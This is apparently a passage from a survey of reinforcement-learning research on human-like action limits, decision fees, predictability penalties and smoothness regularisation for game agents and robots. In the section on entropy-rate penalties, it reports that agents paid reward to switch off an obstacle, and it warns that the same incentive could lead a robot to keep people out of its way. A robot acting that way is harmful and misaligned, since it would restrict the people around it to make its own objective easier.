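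The partners also miss small changes. A partner detects a change in speed only when it exceeds 7 to 11 per cent of the last speed it detected, with a fixed minimum threshold for slow movement. A similar rule applies to tilt. Slow drifts therefore build up until the partner detects them. Each of the 45 partners has its own delays and sensitivity.

The only human participants were 20 newcomers who played the game alone in a small pilot. The researchers compared them, on 22 features of play, with 45 agents that had these limits and 45 that didn't.

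| Feature | People | Agents with limits | Agents without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Time with no control pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |

The agents with limits were closer to people on 15 of the 22 features. On a combined measure of distance, they were 4.1 from the human players, compared with 7.4 for the agents without limits. Two random halves of the human group were about 1.2 apart, so the agents with limits were more human-like but still easy to tell from people.

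The agents with limits corrected a tilt more than twice as fast as people did, and faster than their own built-in delays would seem to allow. They were probably predicting the tilt and correcting it in advance, as other delayed agents learn to do. Giving agents human delays can therefore make their button presses last about as long as people's without making their timing human.

The agent meant to work with people has none of these limits. It trains with slow partners so that it learns to work with slow teammates. Simmons and colleagues compared it with agents trained in three other ways, pairing each with new artificial partners.

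| Partners during training | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with human limits | 203 | 267 |
| A population of trained agents | 278 | 243 |
| Agents saved at different stages of training | 280 | 233 |
| One partner learning alongside | 243 | 223 |

Only the agent trained with human-like limits scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with familiar ones. But every agent did worst with the slow partners, so this agent's score was bound to rise when it moved from them to easier ones. In comparisons limited to kinds of partner that were new to both agents, it scored about the same as the agents in the second and third rows and 27 points higher than the agent in the last row.

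It did score 21 points more with slow partners than the agent trained with partners from different stages, but it was the only agent that had practised with slow partners. Whether this advantage would carry over to real people depends on how closely the simulated partners resemble them. Simmons and colleagues planned to test this by having 100 people play with all four kinds of agent, but had not yet run that study when they reported these results.

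Even a good result with human partners would not show that they understood the agent, because an agent can adapt to a slow teammate who has no idea what it will do next. The simulated partners could not see when the main engine was firing, and they didn't learn during the agent's training, so the agent had little to gain from making its intentions clear. In the planned questionnaire, people will say whether each agent seemed to adapt to them, but asking them to predict the next engine burn would show whether they could read the agent.

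### Following StarCraft at match speed

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) in effect tested how well people would follow an AI agent if an action cap made it play exactly like a human professional. They wanted to study how experienced players make sense of an AI agent but could not find one that played well enough. Instead they used a recording of two StarCraft II professionals, hid the players' names and told participants that one was an AI with some flaws. Participants generally believed this.

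Twenty students who played StarCraft watched a 16-minute recording in pairs, talking aloud and writing down the decisions they thought mattered most. They could pause, rewind or slow down the recording, and they took 34 minutes on average. The three slowest pairs noted about twice as many decisions as the three fastest, although writing notes itself takes time. One participant said there was "just so much happening all at once".

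More time didn't solve the problem entirely. Players built new bases eight times, and most pairs considered these events important, but only one pair noted all eight. Seven pairs noted some, and two noted none. The researchers traced nine misses to distractions, eight of which were fights or units that might be about to fight. Participants also largely stopped recording scouting once fighting began, though the players were still doing it.

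Some pairs missed a new base 90 seconds into the game, when the map had just 13 objects, so speed can't explain the miss. Participants looked at whatever was most eye-catching, and an action cap would not make an important but dull event stand out.

Of the 202 questions participants asked each other, 148 were about what a player had done or the state of the game, and only 21 were about why a player had or hadn't done something.

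Professional commentators have a similar focus. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied 16 of them across ten matches, all between human players. Only 33 of the commentators' 1,024 explanations, about 3 per cent, dealt with why a player had or hadn't acted. Dodge and colleagues suggest that expert viewers may not need such explanations, or that new events arrive too quickly for commentators to connect past events with present ones. If the second reason is right, commentators might explain strategy more often in slower matches.

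More than a third of the commentators' explanations covered what a player could have done or what might happen next. The commentators knew the game well enough to anticipate moves without explaining the reasons behind them.

They could also see both players' units, which the players could not, but they still missed events. While one pair had the camera on a fight, a second fight destroyed a base elsewhere, and the pair had to work out afterwards what had happened.

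Developers might help viewers more directly, without slowing the AI agent, by providing two displays that commentators relied on. Commentators almost always kept a list on screen of the units and buildings each player had under construction, which gives some warning of what is coming. They also switched 36 times to what a single player could see, usually to judge how much that player's scouting had revealed.

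These studies measured what people noticed, asked and said, but did not score whether their explanations were right. Still, knowledgeable viewers had trouble keeping up with recordings of players limited by human hands and eyes. They would have the same trouble with an AI agent capped at professional speed, plus any caused by unfamiliar strategies.

### Goals that observers supply

People watching an agent tend to explain it as they would a person. For *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues interviewed nine people as they watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. The program learned by updating a table of how well each move had worked from each square. Viewers described it as remembering, realising and thinking. Some inferred that it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include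 safety.

The setting encouraged such answers, because the program appeared on screen as an elf and the interviewer asked what was going on in its "brain". For a second study, with 34 people online, Hilpert and colleagues replaced the elf with a cone-shaped robot, dropped the question about the brain, and added a task in which a robot arm pushed medicine across a tabletop. Participants still credited the robots with plans and reasoning. One said that a cleaning robot had split the room into four quadrants and worked from right to left, though the robot's table contained no such plan.

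The same participants judged the robots' progress well. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose steadily, and they correctly noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the robot arm learned faster later. Viewers can therefore judge an agent's performance accurately while misunderstanding the reasons for its behavior.

Splitting the video may encourage people to say more. In the interviews, people who saw the learning process in short clips made about three times as many statements as those who saw it without a break. This is weak support for pausing an agent to let people think, because there were only nine people and those who said more were not necessarily right.

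None of these agents had human-like limits, so the study doesn't show that human-like movement makes people more likely to assume human goals. There is some reason to expect that it does, because shaking, an odd grip or a humanly impossible burst of commands reminds viewers that the agent is not a person. A constraint that removes those reminders doesn't change the agent's goals.

What viewers believe about a player also affects how they explain its behavior. One of Penney's participants, who had been told that a human professional was an AI, said that "he must have been programmed to spam", meaning to repeat an action over and over. People often do this in StarCraft. Viewers could make the opposite mistake with a human-looking agent that isn't labeled as an AI. Guo and colleagues warn that people could use human-like agents to deceive others, for example by cheating in competitive games.

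### Whether looking human helps people understand

The evidence gives little reason to assume that people will understand play because it is human-like. In the door task, judges could tell what an agent was doing even when its movements looked inhuman. Viewers of the StarCraft recording missed decisions they cared about, even though the play was entirely human. One of AlphaStar's professional advisers credited it with human speed but still found its play "unimaginably unusual".

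The link between human-likeness and teamwork is more plausible but also unproven. The Lunar Lander partners played more like people than ordinary agents did, but training with them didn't produce a better all-round teammate. That training may still produce a better teammate for people, which Simmons and colleagues' larger study was designed to test.

Understanding could help teamwork, because a person who knows what an agent will do next can prepare for it. But the studies here measured either understanding or teamwork, never both. An experimenter could adapt the viewer test suggested for AlphaStar by having people play with a constrained and an unconstrained version of the same agent and say, at each pause, what it would do next and why. User studies of robots already use similar questions.

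The "why" matters because two viewers can make the same prediction for different reasons. The robot arm in Hilpert's study was rewarded for moving the medicine towards a target and getting it there. A viewer who thinks the arm wants to help the patient and one who knows its reward will both expect it to push the box across the table. They will disagree only if the patient's hand gets in the way, when the first viewer may expect the arm to stop even though its reward doesn't depend on avoiding the hand. A test of understanding would need to include such cases. Making the arm move more smoothly or slowly would not by itself reveal the difference.

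## Agents that pay for each decision

Subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward for every decision it makes itself can make its actions fewer and more informative. The agent learns to decide for itself only when it expects to gain more than the penalty, so its few decisions should show which moments it treats as important.

### The fee and the rule

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) modifies the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task, by charging the agent a fee η for each action it chooses itself. At every step, the agent can instead defer for free to a fixed default policy, which can be any rule for choosing actions, even a random one.

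The rule for when to act comes from comparing the two options. Let q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s and then playing as well as possible, counting later fees but leaving out the present one. If the default policy picks action a with probability d(a), then

value of acting = max q(s, a) − η

value of deferring = Σ d(a) · q(s, a)

The agent should therefore act only when

max q(s, a) − Σ d(a) · q(s, a) > η

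The left side is the gain from choosing the best action over letting the default choose. Jacq and colleagues call it the "lazy-gap". (One corollary in their paper prints the condition the wrong way round.)

Suppose an agent faces four moments and the fee is 0.1.

| Moment | Gain over deferring | Gain minus fee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | −0.08 | Defer |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.40 | Act |
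| Third | 0.01 | −0.09 | Defer |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.70 | Act |

If the gains add up, acting twice earns 1.30 − 0.20 = 1.10, while acting all four times earns 1.33 − 0.40 = 0.93. By acting twice, the agent loses only 0.03 of the task reward, and an observer has two decisions to study instead of four.

The observer can't tell from these two decisions that the fourth moment mattered more than the second, because both gains exceed the fee. Retraining the agent with a fee of 0.6 would show the difference, because the agent would then act only at the fourth moment. With a fee above 0.8, it would never act.

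### Where the agents acted

Jacq and colleagues first tried the method on small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross three rivers by slippery bridges, losing 100 points if it fell in and earning 1 for reaching the goal. The default policy was perfect everywhere except on the bridges, where it moved at random. The agent's gain from acting was zero everywhere except on the bridges. This confirms that the rule works, though the researchers had put all of the default's faults where they expected the agent to act.

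In a second world, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, and the default was random everywhere. As the penalty for each decision rose from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent acted in fewer places. At 0.05, it acted only to pass between rooms or when it was near the treasure.

The researchers then trained agents on Atari games, again with a random default. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the agent acted just before the ball arrived. In Bowling, it acted while aiming and deferred once the ball was rolling, when its actions no longer had an effect. In Ms Pacman, it mostly deferred, but acted to escape ghosts, to reach the power-ups that let it eat them, or to collect several bonuses in a row.

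The fee often lowered the score only slightly. In Gravitar, the agent with the fee got almost 100 per cent of a standard agent's score while acting on less than a tenth of steps. In Zaxxon, it got 80 per cent while acting on less than 30 per cent of steps. It beat the standard agent in Private Eye while acting on a fifth of steps, and in Frostbite a low fee doubled the score. Each figure is an average of only three training runs. The researchers chose these games because they are hard to explore, so the standard agent may be a weak benchmark.

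Random default moves probably helped in some of these games by making the agent explore. Jacq and colleagues tested this by adding an apple worth 0.1 to the treasure world. Without a fee, agents settled for the apple. With a fee of 0.03 they kept exploring and found the treasure, but with a fee of 0.05 they never acted. A fee can therefore improve performance or ruin it, and a helpful fee may be only slightly smaller than a harmful one.

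Only Jacq and colleagues judged whether the results were interpretable. They showed selected stretches of play and reported that the timing of the agent's actions matched their intuitions. Most people already know when a Breakout player has to move, so these games are a sensible first check, but they don't show that the method would help someone understand an unfamiliar strategy. The researchers also say that the method does not explain why an agent acts. An observer may see that Ms Pacman's move near a ghost mattered without knowing whether the agent was fleeing or attacking.

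An agent without a default can also learn when to decide. In *Towards TempoRL*, Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues train agents to choose both an action and how long to commit to it. These agents decide less often, but they are always carrying out an action they chose, so their actions don't distinguish the moments that matter from the rest.

### Paying for information

*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) penalizes an agent for the information it takes from its observations instead of for its actions. The agent can act at every step, but it can take in only a limited number of bits.

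One network turns each observation into a short internal summary, z, and the agent chooses its action from that summary alone. A second network predicts the next summary from the present summary and action. The agent pays only for what it failed to predict:

information cost = log (probability of z given the observation) − log (probability of z given the prediction)

Suppose an observation makes a particular summary certain. If the agent had given that summary a probability of one in eight beforehand, the penalty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The penalty is 1 bit if the probability was one half, and zero if the agent was already sure.

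The agent can use fewer bits by predicting better or by staying in situations that are easy to predict. The second method changed its strategy in a driving simulator that rewarded speed. Agents with tighter limits on bits overtook fewer cars, and when they had to stay in their lane, they left a longer gap to the car in front. The agent used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, and it avoided this by staying more than 30 metres back.

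Here the agent's plan clearly changed, and people would probably find the resulting driving easier to follow. For most of the action limits in games, it is unclear whether the agent's plans changed. The number of bits used at each moment could also show an observer when the agent is paying attention. In a simulated running task, the agent took more bits from observations that mattered more for its future reward.

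Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent that uses little enough information could do nearly as well without its observations. If C is the information it uses over an episode, in natural units of about 1.44 bits each, and R is the highest possible return, then relying on its own predictions instead of observations lowers its expected return by at most R√(C/2). An observer who knew such an agent's plan at the start could predict most of what followed. With C = 0.02 the loss is at most a tenth of R, but once C reaches 2 the bound allows a loss of all of R. An agent using 0.3 bits per observation, one of the tightest limits in the experiments, passes that point after about ten observations. The bound is therefore of little use for predicting how well the trained agents would do without observations, although they did cope better than others when observations went missing.

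At 0.3 bits per observation, the agent scored 3,562 points in a simulated walking task, while the best alternative compression method scored 1,978. This shows that the agent used its bits efficiently, but not how many points it lost because of the limit. The researchers acknowledge that agents using few bits will often score lower on the task they trained for, and they think this loss is probably unavoidable.

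### Paying for unpredictability

A designer can also charge for unpredictable behaviour directly. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train agents to maximise

total reward − k × entropy rate

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows the states so far. It is zero if the next state is always certain and one bit per step if two next states are always equally likely. The weight k sets the size of the penalty. During training, a network learns to predict the next state, and the agent's penalty is larger where the predictions are less accurate.

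The table shows the average reward of three simulated walking robots as the penalty rose. Each figure comes from ten agents.

| Weight k | Walker | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,145 | 3,014 | 5,192 |
| 0.05 | 3,414 | 3,185 | 5,116 |
| 0.1 | 2,279 | 2,634 | 5,342 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | 1,612 | 5,687 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | 1,218 | 4,463 |

A light penalty reduced reward little or not at all. The heaviest reduced it by about 60 per cent for Walker and Ant and by 14 per cent for HalfCheetah. Results typically varied by more than 1,000 points between runs, so the small differences near the top of the table mean little. Ant's runs lasted longer under the heaviest penalty, but it earned only 1.2 points a step instead of 3.7, so it may have become predictable partly by doing less.

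The penalty had opposite effects in two driving tasks. On a highway, agents slowed down and stopped overtaking, much like the agents with limited information. Their total reward rose from 18.9 to about 21 because their runs lasted longer. At a roundabout, which was the main source of uncertainty, a heavily penalised agent drove at a constant high speed to get through it quickly. It earned 18 points, while the best agents earned about 29. Its constant speed was easy to predict, but its runs were shorter, perhaps because it crashed more often.

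In a further test, the agent could give up a little reward to switch off a moving obstacle. Agents with the penalty consistently did so, and then moved around freely. This is harmless with an obstacle in a grid, but people are often the least predictable part of a robot's surroundings, so the same incentive could lead a robot to keep them out of the way.

In theory the penalty depends only on how random the outcome of each action is, so in an environment with no randomness it is zero for every policy, however intricate. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy achieves the lowest possible entropy rate, but such a policy could follow an elaborate plan that nobody understands, even if someone who had watched it often enough could predict it from memory. The researchers measured predictability with their prediction network and did not ask people to predict anything.

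*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) penalises the agent's actions more directly. The penalty depends on the number of bits needed to describe the whole sequence of actions to someone who has already seen the states. This favours simple links between state and action. Unlike a smoothness penalty, it penalises an abrupt action only a little if the state makes that action easy to predict.

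Other recent work keeps the default policy but penalizes the agent according to how far it departs from it. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a penalty at every step for the difference between the outcomes the agent makes likely and those the default would produce. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty, known as a Kullback–Leibler penalty. If the default leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, shifting the odds to 60–40 incurs a penalty of about 0.02 units, and shifting them to 99–1 incurs about 0.64. Because the penalty for small departures is so low, the agent has reason to make them almost everywhere. This is mathematically convenient, but an observer can't separate acting from deferring as clearly as with a fixed penalty for each decision.

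### Fees and caps

In the four-moment example, an agent that knew all the gains in advance would act at the second and fourth moments under a cap of two actions, the same result as with the fee of 0.1. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes this link formally, saying that a fee can act as the "shadow price" of a budget, meaning the value of having a slightly larger budget. It also warns that a fixed fee may not keep an agent within its budget, so the designer has to check the total separately.

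A cap and a fee affect an agent differently when the value of acting varies. Suppose a fight offers 50 chances to act, each worth 0.05, and nothing else in the game is worth more. An agent with a cap of 50 can save all its actions for the fight, as AlphaStar's first cap let it do in combat. An agent with a fee of 0.1 per action would defer all 50 times. The fee is the same at every moment, so the agent gains nothing by saving actions for later. But if each action in the fight were worth 0.5, the agent would take all 50, so a designer who needs to guarantee a maximum speed still needs a cap over a short period.

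A fee also makes an action easier to interpret. Under a fee of 0.1, every action means that the agent expected to gain more than 0.1. Under a cap, the threshold changes with the number of actions left. An agent with one action left may pass up a valuable chance, while one with plenty left near the end can act for a tiny gain. Once the agent has used up its allowance, it can take only the "null action", as *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) notes for problems of this kind. An observer who doesn't know that the allowance is gone could conclude that the agent sees no need to act.

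*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) shows an agent how many web searches it has left and trains it to spread them well. *Learning When to Refine* (2026) sets a fixed budget for corrections to a physics simulation and blocks any choice that would keep the agent from using exactly that amount. This removes the need to tune a penalty for each correction, but the agent must use its whole budget even if the simulation barely needs correcting, so a correction is weaker evidence that something was wrong. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares rewards that penalise an agent only for exceeding its budget with rewards that penalise it from the first action. It also covers a mix in which the penalty grows the more often the agent exceeds its budget. Eysenbach and colleagues use a similar mix, setting a limit on average information and letting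 training adjust the penalty per bit until the agent meets it.

### What the default hides

An agent's rare actions are informative only to an observer who understands what would have happened without them. Suppose that turning left is worth 1.0 and turning right 0.2. If the default turns either way with equal probability, it earns 0.6 on average. Choosing left gains 0.4, which is more than the 0.1 fee, so the agent acts. If the default already turns left nine times in ten, it earns 0.92 on average. Choosing left then gains only 0.08, so the agent leaves the turn to the default. The stakes are the same in both cases, but an observer who treats every action as a sign of importance would see only the first as important.

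Deferring means that the default policy is good enough, even if the moment is dangerous. On the bridges, a wrong step lost the agent 100 points. If the default policy had been perfect there too, the agent would never have acted, and its record would have been misleading because it would not have shown this danger.

Jacq and colleagues recognise that the choice of default matters. They argue that a random default is the simplest, because the agent then chooses a move only where a particular choice is clearly better than chance. But a random default also fills the screen with meaningless movement. In Gravitar, it produced more than nine-tenths of the moves, and a spectator cannot tell which moves the agent chose unless the display marks them, as the researchers did by colouring frames.

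A competent default reduces the noise, but the agent's actions then mainly show where the default is weak. In a longer version of their paper, Jacq and colleagues used half-trained agents as defaults across 60 Atari games. With a penalty of 0.05 per intervention, the new agents improved faster than agents trained from scratch, but ended up no better overall. The new agents' interventions would help an engineer find the half-trained agent's mistakes, but a newcomer would first have to learn how the half-trained agent played.

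The easiest default to read may be a person's own behavior. Jacq and colleagues mention self-driving cars that leave the driving to a human except in critical situations. The driver knows what they were about to do, so when the car takes over, they can compare its action with their own intention. They might still not understand why it acted, and in an emergency they might have no time to work it out.

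## Smoothness penalties in robot control

A learned controller for a drone or robot arm often reverses its commands far more than the task requires. Engineers discourage this with smoothness penalties, mainly to protect hardware and save energy. Steadier movement might also make a robot's behavior easier to follow.

### Why learned controllers oscillate

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the problem in a very simple task. The controller receives the gap between a number and its target, and its action changes the number directly. The best action is to move by exactly the gap, but trained controllers behaved more like an on-off switch. If the gap is 0.3 and the controller pushes only by +0.5 or −0.5, it overshoots by 0.2, then pushes back by 0.5 and is 0.3 short again, so it alternates forever.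 The researchers suspected that controllers develop this behavior early in training and never lose it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, attribute oscillation to rapid noise in the inputs and to neural networks whose output can jump when the input barely changes. Mysore and colleagues also found that networks seem more prone to oscillate when they can send commands much faster than the machine responds. Engineers therefore have a reason unrelated to fairness to limit the action rate.

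Besides wearing out parts, rapid reversals waste power and overheat motors. They also make controllers trained in simulation, as most are, work worse on real robots. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a controller, without smoothing, to hold the tip of a robot arm near a target. The tip stayed within 10 cm of the target every time in simulation, but for only 3 of 36 targets on the real arm, because the arm kept swinging.

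An obvious remedy is to filter the commands before they reach the motors. When Mysore and colleagues tried this on a trained network, the results ranged from slight overshoot to a total loss of control, probably because the network had learned how the machine responds without a filter. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, call filters effective and common in robotics, but point out that a controller trained with one needs a record of past actions and observations.

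Another remedy is to subtract a smoothness penalty from the reward. If the penalty is too large, the robot may barely move, and if it is too small, the oscillation continues. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, reports that reward penalties limited how closely the robot followed recorded human motion. But a version with no smoothing had more high-frequency jitter than the reference controller on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips.

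### The CAPS penalty

Mysore and colleagues left the reward alone and changed the objective that training uses to adjust the policy. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), maximises

J − λT · ‖π(s(t)) − π(s(t+1))‖ − λS · ‖π(s(t)) − π(s̄)‖

Here J is the ordinary objective, π(s) is the action the policy chooses in state s, and s̄ is a random state close to s(t). The weights λT and λS set the strength of the two penalties. The training algorithm can compute directly how to adjust the network to reduce the penalties, instead of finding out by trial and error which actions lower the reward.

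The first penalty, the temporal term, measures the difference between successive actions. A controller that alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 changes its action by 1.0 each step, so with λT set to 1 it receives a total penalty of 10 over ten steps. A controller that raises its action by 0.1 each step receives a total penalty of 1 over the same period.

The second penalty, the spatial term, applies to the difference between actions in similar states. Suppose a controller pushes forward by 0.3 when a sensor reads 2.00 metres and backward by 0.3 when it reads 2.01. A centimetre of sensor noise could then keep reversing the motor. The spatial term penalizes this difference of 0.6 even if the two readings never follow each other in training.

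### The drone flights

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a quadrotor drone. The controller had to turn the drone at the rates a pilot requested. They compared it with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with a carefully designed reward, and with a PID controller, a standard type that engineers tune without machine learning. The oscillation score breaks the motor commands into frequencies and gives the most weight to fast, strong components, so a lower score means smoother commands.

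| Controller, in real flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Oscillation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both terms) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79 per cent higher. Mysore and colleagues base their claim of an almost 80 per cent power saving on the drop in current. They still call the tracking good because an average error below 10 degrees a second was acceptable for flight. Much of the saving was possible without CAPS, since the PID controller drew 65 per cent less current than Neuroflight and tracked slightly better.

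The CAPS controllers also trained with a simpler reward, so the penalty is not the only difference in the comparison. But CAPS was clearly more dependable, since all ten controllers trained with it were fit to fly, compared with only a handful of Neuroflight's.

### Penalties that allow necessary changes

CAPS penalizes every change in action, including useful ones. A controller that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05 changes its action by 0.1 each step, so the temporal term penalizes it as much as a controller whose action rises by 0.1 each step.

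In *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead penalize the difference between consecutive changes in the action. The steady controller changes by 0.1 twice, so its penalty is zero, while the alternating one changes by +0.1 and then −0.1, for a penalty of 0.2. Their method, Grad-CAPS, also reduces the penalty when the action has moved a long way over the two steps.

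When the task was to follow a square wave, which jumps between two levels, CAPS rounded off the jumps and lowered the score from −14.3 to −18.6. Grad-CAPS kept the original score. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, CAPS cut the average change in action by 39 per cent and reward by 22 per cent. Grad-CAPS kept all the reward but cut the change by only 10 per cent, so it avoided the loss partly by smoothing less.

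*L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) limits where smoothing applies. It builds on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. If moving 0.1 metres changes the action by 0.3, the ratio is 3. Keeping the constant small everywhere makes a policy smooth but also stops it from responding sharply where it must. L2C2 therefore compares actions only within a small box around the current state, sized by how far the robot moves in one step, so the policy can still behave quite differently in another box.

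A related method, which *DAMP* (2026) uses for humanoid walking, penalises the policy's sensitivity at each state:

average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖²

The expression inside the bars measures how quickly the probability of an action changes as the state changes.

L2C2 often smoothed very little in practice. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, a paper submitted in June 2026, traced this to three faults:

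- L2C2 smooths most strongly at points near the current state, but it measures distance by the input that moves furthest. With 100 inputs, that one averages 99 per cent of the way to the edge of the box, so almost every point gets the weakest smoothing.
- Its measure of the difference between two policies has a maximum. When the policies differ greatly, the measure stops responding, and training gets no signal to bring them together.
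- It averages the penalty over all the data, so the roughest moments get no priority.

The researchers corrected the distance, replaced the measure with one that has no maximum, and gave the worst cases more weight. Adding any one of these fixes to the old method helped little, but removing any one from the new method made it much worse.

They then tested the new version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot's joints moved more smoothly and did less mechanical work than with the ordinary controller, and its error in following speed commands did not differ significantly. In a harder test with sudden sideways commands, the robot fell over with the ordinary controller but kept walking with the smoothed one.

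### Why the temporal term might be enough

Most of this work assumes that a controller needs separate protection against noise, because the temporal term compares only consecutive states. Ahn and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the temporal term also makes actions in similar states more alike.

Suppose two slightly different states, u and v, can both lead to the same next state. The temporal term pulls the actions at u and v towards the action in that next state, and therefore towards each other, although it never compares them directly.

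Numbers show how strong this effect must be. Say the action in the next state is 0.2, and the controller chooses 0.5 at u and 0.3 at v, which are equally common. The squared differences from 0.2 are 0.09 and 0.01, so the average temporal penalty, LT, is 0.05. It has two parts:

- The average of 0.5 and 0.3 is 0.4, which is 0.2 away from the next action and contributes 0.04.
- Each action is 0.1 away from that average, which contributes 0.01.

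Now pick two of the earlier states at random, allowing the same one twice. Half the time their actions are identical, and half the time they differ by 0.2, so the average squared difference, LS, is 0.02. This is always twice the second part. Since the second part can't exceed the whole penalty,

LS ≤ 2 · LT

Driving the temporal penalty towards zero forces the actions taken in states that lead to the same next state to converge. The proof covers only such states, so Ahn and colleagues must also assume that nearby states often lead to the same next states, which is plausible for a moving robot but not guaranteed.

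Their measurements support the assumption. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average squared difference between actions taken in states that lead to nearly the same next state fell from 0.384 to 0.006. On most tasks, noise disturbed these controllers about as little as it disturbed controllers trained with an explicit spatial penalty.

The drone results suggest the opposite. From simulation to real flight, the oscillation score rose about twentyfold for controllers with only the temporal term, compared with eightfold for full CAPS. Ahn and colleagues had better results on a real arm, where their controller oscillated about as much as CAPS on two tasks. It held the tip within 10 cm of 26 of the 36 targets, while CAPS did so for 18. The temporal term may be enough for an arm but leave a drone exposed to noise.

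Their method, CATS, also raises the penalty gradually from zero to full strength over training, so that the controller can learn the task before it has to move smoothly. The schedule mattered on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With the SAC learning method, a controller scored 3,656 points without smoothing, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 with a rising penalty, though the rising penalty left it less smooth.

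### Smoothing the critic

Many robot controllers learn with two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. If the critic rates two very different actions almost equally, tiny changes in the situation can reverse their order and make the actor switch back and forth between them.

*POISE* (2026), a method from November, smooths the critic and leaves the actor's training rule alone. In the simplest case, with one motor, the critic's estimate forms a hill with its best action at the top. When the robot moves on by one step, the slope at the old best action changes by u. If the hill has curvature B, then approximately

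shift in the best action = u ÷ B

reward lost by keeping the old action = u² ÷ 2B

With u = 0.2 and a sharply curved hill (B = 2), the best action shifts by 0.1, and keeping the old action loses 0.01. With the same u and a flatter hill (B = 0.5), the best action shifts by 0.4 and the loss is 0.04. The penalty is proportional to this loss, so it discourages flat hills whose peaks move.

Across six simulated tasks with the learning method TD3, this made controllers 5.9 times smoother on average, compared with 2.2 times for PAVE, an earlier critic method. The controllers also coped better when each action had to last four steps, a limit much like the frame skip used in games. On two walking tasks, controllers smoothed by the rival methods lost 81 to 100 per cent of their reward under this limit, while those trained with *POISE* lost 42 and 34 per cent. A smooth controller loses less because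 its next few commands would have been similar anyway.

### What smoothness costs in reward

Oscillation scores from different tasks are not comparable, so the fairest figures come from experiments that ran several methods on the same task. Ahn and colleagues did this for CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS, CATS and ASAP. ASAP, from Kwak and Hwang's *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, trains each action to match a prediction made from the previous state. LipsNet++ builds limits on sensitivity into the network. The table shows the change from an unsmoothed controller. The learning method was SAC for Ant and PPO for Hopper.

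| Method | Ant: oscillation | Ant: reward | Hopper: oscillation | Hopper: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | −1% | −5% | −59% | −8% |
| L2C2 | 0% | −20% | +29% | +2% |
| Grad-CAPS | −15% | −1% | −50% | +24% |
| ASAP | −40% | −2% | −62% | +5% |
| LipsNet++ | −1% | +17% | −53% | −29% |
| CATS | −76% | +16% | −81% | +13% |

Most of the gains and losses in reward could be due to chance, because the unsmoothed controllers' average rewards have margins of error of 18 per cent on Ant and 26 per cent on Hopper. The large cuts in oscillation are much more reliable.

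The comparison also favours CATS. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for these tasks but took the other methods' settings from earlier work. Where possible, they chose the smoothest setting that kept reward within the unsmoothed controller's margin of error, so the table would rarely include a version of CATS that lost much reward.

The choice of penalty weight matters just as much in *POISE*. On the Hopper task, a weight chosen for Hopper cut oscillation by 79 per cent and reward by 11 per cent, while a single weight used for all tasks cut oscillation by 92 per cent and reward by 26 per cent.

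Smoothing can sharply reduce performance. In the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, Christmann and colleagues found that CAPS reduced the score from 170 to −117. Mysore and colleagues had seen a fall only from 169 to 141 with the same learning method on the same task, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the details of training. Christmann and colleagues also combined penalties with a smoother network design, and report that their best combination was 26.8 per cent smoother with a performance loss of at most 2.8 per cent. That limit can't include Lunar Lander, where both of their combinations scored below −280.

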